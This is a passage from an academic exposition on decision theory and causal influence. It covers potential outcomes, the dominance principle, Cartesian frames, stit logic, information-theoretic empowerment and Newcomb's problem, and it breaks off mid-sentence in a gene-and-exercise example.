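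The value of learning the state before acting is

$$V = \sum_S \mathrm{Cr}(S)\,\max_A U(A,S) \;-\; \max_A \sum_S \mathrm{Cr}(S)\,U(A,S)$$

where $U(A,S)$ is the utility of the outcome of $A$ in $S$. If everything the agent values is unresponsive, then $U(A,S)$ is the same for all acts in any given state. Choosing the best act then makes no difference in either term, and $V = 0$. No information about the state can help her.

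When two acts, $A$ and $B$, matter only through their effect on a single outcome worth 1, an agent without information picks the act more likely to produce it. She misses out in the states where only the other act would have produced the outcome. With information, she would get it in those states too. $V$ is therefore the smaller of her credence that only $A$ would produce the outcome and her credence that only $B$ would. For the coin, both credences are ½.

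### How often the act matters

We know how the coin's states are arranged because we know the rules of the bet, but in medicine people usually know only the probabilities under each act. Suppose that 30 per cent of a population would get lung cancer if they smoked and 10 per cent if they did not. Let $s$ be the share who would get it either way, which can be anything from 0 to 0.1. Then a share of $0.3 - s$ would get it only if they smoked, and $0.1 - s$ only if they did not. Smoking therefore makes a difference to $0.4 - 2s$ of the population, which can be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

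| | $s = 0.1$ | $s = 0.03$ | $s = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer only if they smoke | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Cancer only if they do not | 0 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Cancer either way | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| No cancer either way | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| **Smoking makes a difference** | **0.20** | **0.34** | **0.40** |

If someone adopts these shares as her credences and has the smoker's earlier utilities, then in every column her expected utility is −30 for smoking and −15 for not smoking.

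Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, give the general bounds. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the probabilities of the outcome under the two acts. Write $\tau = p_1 - p_0$ for the average effect and $\rho = p_1 + p_0 - 1$, which measures how common the outcome is. The share $\xi$ of people for whom the act makes a difference satisfies

$$|\tau| \le \xi \le 1 - |\rho|$$

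For smoking, $\tau = 0.2$ and $\rho = -0.6$, which gives 0.2 to 0.4 again. If both probabilities are ½, then $\tau$ and $\rho$ are both zero and $\xi$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The woman calling the coin is at the top of that range and her friend is at the bottom, although the pair of probabilities is the same for both. The range shrinks to a single value only if one of the acts makes the outcome certain or impossible. For example, if nobody got lung cancer without smoking, smoking would make a difference to exactly 30 per cent.

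In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) derive bounds on the share of people in whom smoking would *produce* cancer. Here the bounds are 0.2 and 0.3. They prove that the two probabilities alone are not enough to narrow these bounds, but if we also assume that smoking never prevents cancer, the share is exactly 0.2.

### Whether a choice needs both outcomes

Statisticians call the two entries in a row of the smoker's table her *potential outcomes*. Dawid (2020) argues in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* that a decision-maker doesn't need them. His example is a person with a headache deciding whether to take two aspirins. For each option, she has a probability distribution over how long the headache would last if she chose it. She can compare the two distributions by their averages, by the risk of a very long headache, or by anything else she cares about,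 and choose the option whose distribution she prefers. If she is unsure what the distributions are, she has to consider her uncertainty about each one, but not how the two uncertainties are related.

Potential outcomes add a joint distribution, which describes how her headache with aspirin is related to her headache without it. No data can reveal this relationship, just as the smoker can never find out which state she was in. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Dawid replies that the problem arises only because the theory has split one response into two. He and Senn also doubt that both outcomes exist. They can make sense of this only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine everything that follows, and even then they find it hard to reconcile with an agent who is free to treat the patient or not.

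Looking under the cup would help the woman choose her call, and Dawid's approach can account for the value of that information. The side showing is an ordinary fact, so she only needs the probability of winning with each call given that fact. Potential outcomes are needed only to value a test that would reveal both outcomes directly, like the perfect test imagined for the smoker.

Dawid and Senn also object on ethical grounds to Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl's proposal that doctors consider how many patients a treatment would help and how many it would harm. In Dawid and Senn's example, 49 per cent of patients recover with a treatment and 21 per cent without it, so treating everyone gives the most recoveries. The same figures are compatible with the treatment helping 49 per cent and harming 21 per cent. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, describe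 a proposal on which killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. If a doctor counts it as three times worse, the harm is 3 × 21 = 63 against a benefit of 49, and she withholds the treatment. Then 210 patients in every thousand recover instead of 490. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) makes the general point that when the outcome is death, more people will usually die under such a policy.

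This does not refute a doctor who sincerely thinks that causing a death is worse than allowing one, since she accepts the extra deaths as the lesser evil. But she would be accepting them because of a figure for harm that, as far as the data show, could be anything from 0 to 21 per cent.

Tian and Pearl describe a case in which someone does seem to need the other outcome. Mr B has survived a disease without taking a certain painkiller, and he wonders how risky it would be to start. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users died. Mr B avoided the drug and lived, so neither the trial's 1.6 per cent nor the 0.2 per cent among users by choice is the right figure for him.

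Among 2,000 patients, half of them users, the trial implies that 32 would die if they all took the drug. Two of the 32 are the users who died, so the other 30 are non-users. Those 30 could include any number of the 28 non-users who died without the drug, so between 2 and 30 of the 972 surviving non-users would have died on it. Mr B's risk is therefore between 0.2 and 3.1 per cent.

This is a good use of potential outcomes, but it bounds an ordinary probability under an act. Tian and Pearl point out that a trial on people like Mr B would measure that probability directly. Dawid could treat Mr B's history as background information and ask how likely someone with that history would be to die if he took the drug. Here potential outcomes help to estimate the probability from data about other people, assuming Mr B's susceptibility has not changed since.

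Mueller and Pearl go further and call counterfactual analysis "vital" for decisions. In their example, a treatment has the same average effect on men and women but is safe for women and harmful to men. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) objects that Mueller and Pearl's comparison of analysis with and without counterfactuals is unfair, because they use some of the available data only in the counterfactual analysis. It reports a proof that, given the same data, the two approaches always agree about whether a treatment does harm.

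Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, defend potential outcomes for a different reason. We might want to know how a treatment affects the people who actually take it, who may differ from everyone else. This requires a variable for what each person would take if left alone. Dawid introduces such a variable, which he calls "intention to treat", but removes it from his final diagrams. Richardson and Robins argue that without this variable he cannot express the effect on those who take the treatment, or distinguish a trial that honestly confirms a survey from one in which a testing company has tampered with the measurements to match the survey. They add that potential outcomes do not require untestable claims about how a person's two outcomes are related, since their own models restrict only the outcomes under one intervention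 at a time.

So far the agent has cared only about what actually happens. Koch and Imai consider a judge who can release an arrestee, release him under supervision or detain him, and who regrets detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. If nothing hidden affected both past decisions and their results, the judge can learn from data which policy has the lowest expected loss only if the loss is *additive*, a sum of terms that each involve the outcome under only one act. The judge's regret is such a term, but an extra penalty for releasing someone whose crime supervision would have prevented is not, because it depends on the outcomes under both release and supervision.

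With two acts, additive regret leads to no new choices. Suppose the loss from act $d$ is $\ell(Y(d)) + m(Y(d'))$, where $Y(d)$ is the outcome under the chosen act and $Y(d')$ the outcome under the other. The sum $m(Y(d)) + m(Y(d'))$ is the same whichever act the agent chooses, so we can subtract it without changing the ranking. This leaves $\ell(Y(d)) - m(Y(d))$, which depends only on the actual outcome. With three acts, the subtraction no longer removes every term about the other acts, and the judge can arrive at a policy that no ordinary loss would recommend. But he still needs only the separate distribution under each act. Koch and Imai therefore support Dawid's view of what data can provide, but they let an agent evaluate one act partly by what would have happened under another.

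### What independence implies for choice

If everything the agent values is probabilistically independent of her act, every act has the same expected utility, so she should be indifferent. The woman with the coin should not care which side she calls, even though her call decides the result in both states.

"Everything" has to mean the complete outcome, not each aspect separately. Suppose a manager wants two colleagues to meet. She can toss one coin to send them both to the library or both to the café, or toss a separate coin for each. Either way, each colleague goes to the library with probability ½. But they are certain to meet if she uses one coin and have only an even chance of meeting if she uses two.

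Often one variable is independent of the act and the agent cares about it in combination with what she does. Dawid gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her loss is 1 if it rains and she has left it at home, and 0 otherwise. Let $r$ be the probability of rain, which is the same whatever she does, and add a cost $c$ for carrying the umbrella:

| | Rain ($r$) | No rain ($1 - r$) |
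|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | $-c$ | $-c$ |
| Leave it | −1 | 0 |

Taking the umbrella has expected utility $-c$ and leaving it $-r$, so she should take it if $r > c$. Dawid doubts that this is a causal problem, since her act changes only the loss. But whether it changes only the loss depends on which variable we call the outcome. If the outcome is "getting wet", her act affects it.

Information about an unresponsive variable can also be valuable. With $r = 0.3$ and $c = 0.1$, she takes the umbrella if she has no forecast and gets −0.1. With a perfect forecast, she would carry it only on rainy days and get −0.03 on average. The forecast is worth 0.07 to her because whether she gets wet is responsive to her choice, even though the rain is not.

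For the grower, $p_1 = p_0$ means that her money is all that depends on her act, so she should not spray. But this does not mean that the spray does nothing. It might save the crop in wet years and scorch it in dry ones:

| | Survives either way | Only with spray | Only without spray | Dies either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert spray | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spray that saves and scorches | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

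For both sprays, $p_1 = p_0 = 0.5$, so spraying has an expected utility of 4 and not spraying has 5. Learning her state in advance would be worthless with the inert spray. With the other spray, she would spray only where it saves the crop, and her expected utility would rise to 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8.

### The dominance principle

According to the *dominance principle*, an agent should not choose an act if another available act gives a better outcome in every state. When the states have the same probabilities under both acts, this follows from expected utility. If $A$ dominates $B$, then

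$$EU(A) - EU(B) = \sum_S \mathrm{Cr}(S)\,[U(A,S) - U(B,S)] > 0$$

because no term is negative and some state has positive probability. The agent does not need to know the probabilities. She only needs to know that they are the same in both rows.

If the probabilities depend on the act, the difference has two parts:

$$\sum_S \mathrm{Cr}(S \mid A)\,[U(A,S) - U(B,S)] \;+\; \sum_S [\mathrm{Cr}(S \mid A) - \mathrm{Cr}(S \mid B)]\,U(B,S)$$

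The left-hand sum is the advantage within the columns, and it is still positive. The right-hand sum measures how the act shifts probability between columns, and it can be negative enough to outweigh the left-hand sum. For the student who decides not to study, the sums are 5.6 and −6.3, which leaves her worse off by 0.7.

Does it matter *why* the probabilities are the same in both rows? Suppose that the coin bet pays 10 for a win, with a bonus of 1 for calling heads, whatever the result. We can describe it using winning and losing as the states:

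| | She wins | She loses |
|---|---|---|
| Call heads | 11 | 1 |
| Call tails | 10 | 0 |

Calling heads dominates, and each column has probability ½ in both rows. The advice is correct, since heads has an expected utility of 6 and tails 5. But now use the coin itself as the state:

| | Lands heads | Lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Call heads | 11 | 1 |
| Call tails | 0 | 10 |

The expected utilities are still 6 and 5, but neither call dominates. If the coin has landed tails, calling tails would give her 9 more than calling heads. Looking under the cup is therefore worth 4.5, since it raises her expected utility from 6 to 10.5. Someone who relied on the table of wins and losses would see no value in looking, because they would conclude that calling heads is best whatever the facts are.

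Defining states so that they do not depend on the act, as Savage does, prevents this mistake. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about which kind of independence dominance requires, but the case of a fair coin cannot settle this disagreement, because both would tell her to call heads.

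## When the act determines the outcome, and the degrees in between

A woman who calls a coin she cannot see has an even chance of winning whatever she does. At the opposite extreme, an agent knows exactly what each of her acts will bring. An outcome variable $X$ has *deterministic dependence* on a decision if there is a function $f$ from acts to outcomes such that

$$X[S, A] = f(A) \quad \text{for every possible state } S \text{ and every act } A$$

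*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild 2021) gives the example of a driver choosing a route. The seaside road is slow in the rain and has a good view only in the sun. The highway is fast in any weather. A newly discovered country road is also fast in any weather and has a nice view. The numbers measure how much she likes each result.

| | Rainy | Cloudy | Sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
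| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the seaside road is closed, her act alone fixes how much she will like the journey. Her credences about the weather then drop out of the calculation:

$$EU(A) = \sum_S \mathrm{Cr}(S)\,U(f(A)) = U(f(A))$$

She only has to compare 5 with 6, so a weather forecast would not help her choose. Information about the state is also useless when everything she values is unresponsive to her acts, but here it is useless because her act alone determines the outcome. The forecast becomes useful when the seaside road reopens, because the seaside road is then better than the country road if her credence in sun exceeds her credence in cloud plus five times her credence in rain.

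The agent also has to know the function from acts to outcomes. Suppose one of two unlabelled switches turns on a lamp. The wiring determines which one, but she gives some credence to each possibility, so each counts as a state and neither switch has a fixed result for her. The function may also be constant. If the lamp has no bulb, the room stays dark whichever switch she flips, so the outcome is trivially a function of her act but does not respond to it. Deterministic dependence therefore involves influence only if at least two acts lead to different outcomes.

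### A spray that never fails

For the grower, the most favourable case is $p_1 = 1$ and $p_0 = 0$, in which she gains 9 by spraying.

Not spraying is still better by 1 in each column of her table. But two of the four cells now describe outcomes that cannot happen, a sprayed crop that dies and an unsprayed crop that survives, and each column compares one of these with an outcome that can happen. Not spraying gains her 1 but loses her 10, because the crop is then certain to die instead of certain to survive, so she is worse off by 9.

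Evidential and causal decision theory agree about this case, and they agree whenever the agent is certain what each act would *cause*. Suppose she is certain that $f(A)$ would result if she did $A$. CDT weights outcomes by how probable they would be if she did $A$, so it gives $f(A)$ a weight of 1. EDT needs her credence in $f(A)$ conditional on $A$. If it is true that $f(A)$ would result from $A$, and she does $A$, then $f(A)$ does result. She could do $A$ without getting $f(A)$ only if that conditional were false, so

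$$\mathrm{Cr}(A \wedge \neg f(A)) \le \mathrm{Cr}(\text{it is false that } f(A) \text{ would result from } A) = 0$$

It follows that $\mathrm{Cr}(f(A) \mid A) = 1$, as long as she gives some credence to doing $A$. Both theories therefore value the act at $U(f(A))$.

This holds for all the main versions of CDT. According to *Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory*, the versions differ in how much they assume about what would happen if the agent acted. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper assume that each act would have a definite outcome. Lewis and Skyrms assume only that the outcomes would have definite chances, and Sobel and Joyce do not assume even that. When the act causally determines the outcome, the outcome is definite and has a chance of 1, so these differences have no effect.

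The argument does not work in reverse. An agent can be certain of an outcome given her act because an infallible predictor has foreseen the act, even though the act does not bring about the outcome.

### One act for each state, or one act for all

Deterministic dependence requires every act to have a fixed result. An agent who wants one particular result $x$, such as a living crop, doesn't need a condition this strong. The table gives three conditions, from weakest to strongest.

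| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Responsive: in some state, two acts differ in their results | $\exists S\,\exists A, B:\ X[S,A] \ne X[S,B]$ |
| Within reach: in every state, some act gives $x$ | $\forall S\,\exists A:\ X[S,A] = x$ |
| Ensurable: some act gives $x$ in every state | $\exists A\,\forall S:\ X[S,A] = x$ |

An ensurable result is within reach, because a single act produces it in every state. A result that is within reach but not inevitable is responsive, because there is a state in which one act fails to produce it and another act produces it.

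Neither implication can be reversed. The smoker's health is responsive to her decision, but it is out of reach in the state where she gets cancer whether or not she quits. Winning is within reach for the woman with the hidden coin, because in each state one of the two calls is right. But she cannot ensure a win, because she has to choose a call without knowing the state, and neither call is right in both states.

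Lifting the cup gives her two more options, since she can now let her call depend on what she sees:

| | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Call heads | wins | loses |
| Call tails | loses | wins |
| Call the side showing | wins | wins |
| Call the other side | loses | loses |

The row "call the side showing" ensures a win. She has no more power over the coin than before, but she can now choose a different call for each state.

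An agent who can ensure a result may still prefer not to. Suppose that the spray always saves the crop but that 95 per cent of crops survive without it. Spraying has an expected utility of 9 and not spraying has 9.5, so the grower should accept the 5 per cent risk of losing the crop.

### Ensuring, preventing and controlling

The driver's table is a *Cartesian frame*, a structure that Scott Garrabrant introduced in 2020 to describe what an agent can do. A frame consists of a set of acts, a set of states, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of an act and a state. It is like one of Savage's tables without the credences, and usually without the utilities.

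Garrabrant and colleagues count two acts as the same if they lead to the same world in every state, and two states as the same if they lead to the same world under every act. In a frame whose worlds record only the outcome, all the columns are identical if the act alone fixes the outcome, so deleting duplicates leaves a single column. If the outcome is unresponsive to the act, all the rows are identical and a single row remains.

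A result such as staying dry corresponds to the set $R$ of worlds in which it holds. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* calls $R$ *ensurable* if some row lies entirely inside $R$, and *preventable* if some row lies entirely outside it. $R$ is *controllable* if it is both.

In the first example, an agent can take an umbrella or leave it, and the weather is either rain or sun. She controls whether she has the umbrella, but not the weather. She has partial control over staying dry, because she can ensure it by taking the umbrella but cannot prevent it if the sun shines. If she sees the weather before choosing, she can also control whether her choice matches it, by taking the umbrella only in rain or only in sun.

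The example then adds a state in which a meteor destroys the Earth before the agent is born. Every row now contains the meteor world. Any result she can ensure must include it, and any result she can prevent must exclude it, so she controls nothing. She can still ensure that *if there is no meteor*, she has an umbrella.

This is a serious limitation for a theory of choice, because a single state, however improbable, can take away an agent's control, and almost every real decision has some improbable state in which the plan fails. One response is to exclude such states by assumption, as *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* suggests. Another is to require less than certainty. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends frames to several agents and calls a result "manageable" if an agent can ensure it provided the others behave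 in particular ways with a given degree of certainty.

Frames also make precise Heckerman and Shachter's point that an agent can observe a variable before she decides only if it is unresponsive. An agent can *observe* whether $R$ holds if, for any two of her acts, she can adopt the policy of doing one if $R$ holds and the other if not. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* proves that if there is at least one state, no result is both observable and controllable.

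To see why, suppose the student with the exam could observe, before deciding, whether she was going to pass. She could then adopt the policy of studying only if she was going to fail. Suppose also that she would pass only by studying. If she is going to pass, she does not study and so fails, and if she is going to fail, she studies and so passes. The policy has no consistent result, so it cannot be one of her options, and passing is not observable. The same argument applies to any state in which one act produces $R$ and another does not. If $R$ is controllable, every state is like this, because one act always produces $R$ and another never does.

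### Seeing to it that something happens

Logicians arrived at similar conditions by studying sentences of the form "she sees to it that $Q$", or *stit* for short. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces the idea to Anselm of Canterbury, around 1100. The first version he knows of with an explicit semantics is Brian Chellas's, from 1969.

In Belnap's account, time branches like a tree. Each moment has one past and many possible futures, and a complete path through the tree is a *history*. An agent's options at a moment divide the histories passing through it into groups. She selects one group by acting, and that group usually contains more than one history because other agents and chance also affect what happens. Belnap requires that any option of one agent be compatible with any simultaneous option of another. This resembles the requirement that every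 cell of a decision table describe something possible.

The version closest to decision theory is the *deliberative stit*, which Belnap credits to Franz von Kutschera and John Horty. Let $H$ be the set of all histories through the present moment, $C$ the group that the agent selects, and $[Q]$ the set of histories in $H$ on which $Q$ is true. She sees to it that $Q$ if and only if

$$C \subseteq [Q] \quad \text{and} \quad [Q] \ne H$$

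The left-hand clause is the *positive condition*, that her choice guarantees $Q$. The right-hand clause is the *negative condition*, that $Q$ was not already settled. Horty and Belnap's *The deliberative stit* (1995) compares this operator with others, including the *achievement stit* that Belnap developed with Michael Perloff, which applies the same two conditions to a present fact and an earlier choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) contrasts the deliberative stit with the *Chellas stit*, which keeps only the positive condition. Under the Chellas stit, an agent sees to it that it rained yesterday, because it rained yesterday in every history still open to her.

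The negative condition implies that an agent who sees to something does not necessarily see to everything that follows logically from it, which seems right for a notion of influence. As Belnap points out, a doctor who sees to it that a wounded man gets a bandage does not thereby see to it that somebody was wounded. It follows logically that somebody was wounded, but that was settled before she arrived.

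The negative condition is weaker than preventability. It requires that $Q$ fail on some history, while preventability requires an act that makes $Q$ fail in every state. The umbrella example separates the conditions, if we assume that the weather is still open when the agent chooses:

| Result | Can she ensure it? | Can she see to it? | Can she control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | no | no | no |
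| It rains or it does not | yes | no | no |
| She stays dry | yes | yes | no |
| She has an umbrella | yes | yes | yes |

On this definition, stit does not require the agent to know what her act will bring about. In the coin bet, if the coin is tossed after she calls heads, it lands heads on some of the histories she selects and tails on others, so she does not see to it that she wins, even if she does win. But if the coin is already showing heads under the cup, it shows heads on every history still open. Calling heads then guarantees a win and calling tails would not have, so she meets both conditions and sees to it that she wins, even though she was only guessing.

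Her chance of winning is ½ in both cases, and a decision table would be the same for both. The columns of a decision table represent what the agent is unsure of, including facts that are already settled, while the branches of a stit model represent only what is still open. So stit may be the better guide to what she brought about, but she cannot use it to decide what to call. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) belongs to a line of work that tries to address this limitation. It builds on Horty's theory of what agents ought to do, and starts from the idea that people should be excused for failing to fulfil an obligation if they do not know how. If the woman had promised to win the bet, she could have kept her promise, but she had no way of knowing how.

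### How much difference an act makes

The grower cannot use any of these conditions to decide whether to buy a spray that raises her crop's chance of survival from 0.4 to 0.6, because spraying influences survival but does not ensure it.

The difference $p_1 - p_0$ is 0.2, which is above her threshold of 0.1, so she should buy the spray. The difference is 0 when survival is independent of spraying, 1 when the crop survives if and only if she sprays, and −1 when it survives if and only if she doesn't. This measure of influence is hard to improve on for her purpose, because the value of spraying depends on the probabilities only through their difference. But one number is enough here because there are only two outcomes. If the crop could also survive in part, she would need to know how spraying changes the probability of each outcome and how much each outcome is worth to her.

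### Influence in bits

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposes a general measure of how much control an animal or robot has over what happens to it. The measure comes from information theory, works for any number of acts and outcomes, and does not use utilities. It treats the agent's situation as a communication channel, where the act is the signal sent and the later outcome, as the agent perceives it, is the signal received. Counting the agent's possible acts would not measure its control, since several acts may have the same effect and one act may have several.

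Imagine an observer who sees the outcome and tries to work out which act the agent performed. Let $q(A)$ be the probability with which the agent performs each act. On average, the outcome gives the observer

$$I = \sum_{A,x} q(A)\,P_A(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P_A(x)}{\sum_{B} q(B)\,P_B(x)}$$

bits of information about the act. *Empowerment* is the *channel capacity*, the largest value that $I$ can take for any choice of $q$.

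If the outcome is independent of the act, the observer learns nothing and the capacity is 0 bits. If two acts fix two different outcomes, the observer can always identify the act, and the capacity is 1 bit. Now let the crop survive with probability 0.9 if the grower sprays and 0.1 if she does not. The best $q$ is an even mixture of the two acts, which leaves the observer with 1 bit of uncertainty before seeing the crop. Afterwards he can identify the act with 90 per cent confidence, and his remaining uncertainty is

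$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

The capacity is therefore about 0.53 bits.

*Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013) emphasises that capacity concerns only how the agent *could* affect the world, so the mixture $q$ does not represent what she is likely to do. Capacity therefore avoids Spohn and Levi's objection to EDT, that a deliberating agent should have no credences about her own acts. Klyubin and colleagues also note that the information between two variables is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which causes which. Capacity is asymmetric because it assumes that someone can set the act freely. The probabilities $P_A(x)$ must therefore describe what would happen if the agent did $A$, as they do in CDT.

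The number of bits depends on what counts as a different outcome. Turning a page with the left hand or the right gives the same result if we count only which page is showing, but different results if we also count what the reader feels in her hands. When each act leads to its result with certainty, the capacity is $\log_2$ of the number of results we distinguish. The definition in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future the agent wants to control.

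The capacity also depends on whether we calculate it before or after fixing the state. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) distinguishes *context-free* empowerment, which averages the probabilities over the states and then calculates the capacity, from *context-dependent* empowerment, which calculates the capacity in each state and then takes the average. For the hidden coin, the context-free figure is 0 bits, because she wins with probability ½ whichever side she calls. The context-dependent figure is 1 bit, because her call decides the result in each state.

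If there are two acts and two outcomes, and each state fixes the outcome of each act, then a state contributes 1 bit to the context-dependent figure when the act makes a difference there and 0 when it does not. The figure is the average over states, so it equals the probability that the act makes a difference, which is Dawid and Senn's $\xi$. It is 0.4 bits for the spray that saves the crop in wet years and scorches it in dry ones, and 0 for the inert spray, although both have a context-free capacity of 0. Because the context-dependent figure equals $\xi$, the two survival probabilities are usually not enough to calculate it. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the figure could be anything from 0.8 to 1 bit.

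### Why capacity does not guide choice

The grower could compare several sprays by context-free capacity, by the difference in probability, or by what she would gain from using them:

| Survival if she sprays | Survival if she does not | Difference | Capacity (bits) | Gain from spraying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 1 |
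| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.53 | −9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −11 |

Swapping $p_1$ and $p_0$ leaves the capacity unchanged, because the observer can identify the act just as well when survival is evidence that she did *not* spray. But she should spray when $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_0 = 0.1$, and should not when the values are swapped. Capacity measures how well the outcomes distinguish her acts, and it doesn't depend on which outcome she wants.

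Capacity can also misrank two sprays that both help. A spray that raises survival from 0 to 0.08 has a higher capacity than one that raises it from 0.4 to 0.6, but only the second is worth buying. With the first spray, a living crop proves that the grower sprayed, while with the second, a living crop is only weak evidence of spraying and a dead one only weak evidence against it. Conclusive evidence contributes many bits even when it is rare, but the grower cares about how many crops survive.

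Capacity can still rule out a purchase, although no amount of it is enough to recommend one. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that capacity is always at least $(p_1 - p_0)^2 / (2 \ln 2)$, so a difference of more than 0.1 requires a capacity of more than about 0.007 bits. The grower can reject a spray with less than that without knowing anything else about it.

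Klyubin and colleagues suggested that capacity might help an animal choose between *situations*, rather than between acts with a known goal, since having more options is useful for many purposes. Money, for example, gives a person more options whatever she wants. This use is more plausible, but it has problems too. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares capacity with a person's probability of attaining each of the goals she might have. In one example, a robot decides what a person's acts will control over three steps. It can give her a board of seven switches that she has no use for, or the means to reach any one of four goals. The board has a capacity of 9 bits and the second option only about 3.7, so a robot that maximises her capacity gives her the board, and she can attain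 none of her goals.

A sensor that ignored the switches would fix that example, but not another from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. A person has one of two goals, and a device gives her what she is aiming for 90 per cent of the time. If someone rewires it so that each goal leads to the other's result, she never gets what she wants, but her behaviour still reveals 0.9 bits about her goal, exactly as before. They prove that no measure that stays the same when the goals are relabelled can guarantee any probability of success.

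The example assumes that she keeps acting as before. A grower who learned that the effects of spraying and not spraying had been swapped would not spray. Her expected utility would be 9, more than the 8 she got from spraying, because she would also save the cost of the spray. If nobody tells her about the swap, she no longer knows which act leads to which outcome, and capacity does not measure that knowledge.

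Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how often the measures diverge in less contrived cases, using 1,000 randomly generated environments of 50 states each. They left out useless switches and rewired devices, and every outcome was something the person might want. Even so, the ranking of states by capacity and the ranking by a score based on attainment had an average correlation of only 0.58, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

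## Correlation between act and outcome without influence

The grower's two survival probabilities described what the spray would do to her crop. Often an agent has less useful information: she knows how often an act and an outcome have occurred together. This may be because the act influences the outcome or because some earlier fact influences both. If an earlier fact influences both, an agent can be almost certain that she will get what she wants if she acts in a certain way, and equally certain that the act does nothing to bring it about.

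### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard example in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing a thousand dollars and an opaque box. She can take only the opaque box (*one-boxing*) or take both (*two-boxing*). Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice. If he expected her to take one box, he put a million dollars in the opaque box, and if he expected her to take both, he left it empty. She knows all this, and she knows that he is right about 99 per cent of the people who take one box and 99 per cent of those who take both. She cares only about money, so the table is in dollars.

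| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Taking both dominates. Her choice cannot change what the predictor did yesterday, so CDT gives each column the same weight in both rows, and the expected value of taking both is 1,000 higher whatever the weights are.

EDT uses her credences conditional on each act:

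$$EU_e(\text{one box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

$$EU_e(\text{both}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

So EDT recommends one-boxing by a margin of 979,000. Taking both boxes gains 1,000 whatever the opaque box contains, but that box is less likely to contain the money if the agent takes both, which EDT counts as a loss of 980,000. The student's decision not to study made failure more likely, whereas the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem changes only the agent's evidence about what is in the box, not the contents.

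The predictor can be much worse than this and the two theories will still disagree. Let $b$ be her credence that he predicted correctly given that she takes one box, and $a$ the same credence given that she takes both. Write $M$ for the million and $T$ for the thousand. EDT recommends one box when

$$bM > (1-a)M + T, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \frac{a+b}{2} > \frac{1 + T/M}{2} = 0.5005$$

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, calls the average of $a$ and $b$ the predictor's average estimated reliability, and points out that 0.5005 is not a high standard. Someone who guesses slightly better than chance would meet it. The threshold is low because the million is much larger than the thousand. If the predictor offered two thousand dollars instead of a million, his average reliability would have to exceed 0.75.

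### Two tables for one problem

A follower of EDT can also describe the problem with states that are probabilistically independent of her act:

| | Predictor is right (0.99) | Predictor is wrong (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates in this table, and the ordinary formula, with one weight per column, again gives 990,000 and 11,000. A follower of CDT will object that the agent can influence which column she is in. If the million is in the box, she makes the predictor right by taking one box and wrong by taking both. The evidentialist likewise objects to the earlier table, because the million is 99 times as probable if she takes one box as if she takes both. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts it, each side accuses the other of the student's mistake. Requiring the states to be probabilistically independent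 of the acts leads to EDT, while requiring only causal independence leads to CDT.

Philosophers have not settled the matter. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0 per cent chose both boxes and 31.2 per cent chose one.

### When a correlation hides an influence

In Newcomb's problem the act is correlated with something it does not influence. The opposite can also happen. Suppose that exercise lowers everyone's risk of a disease by 0.2, but that a gene raises the risk by 0.4:

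| Probability of disease | Exercises | Does not exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the gene | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Does not carry it | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Half the population carries the gene, which also makes people keen on exercise. Carriers make up 75 per cent of those who exercise and 25 per cent of those who do not. The rates of disease in the two groups are therefore

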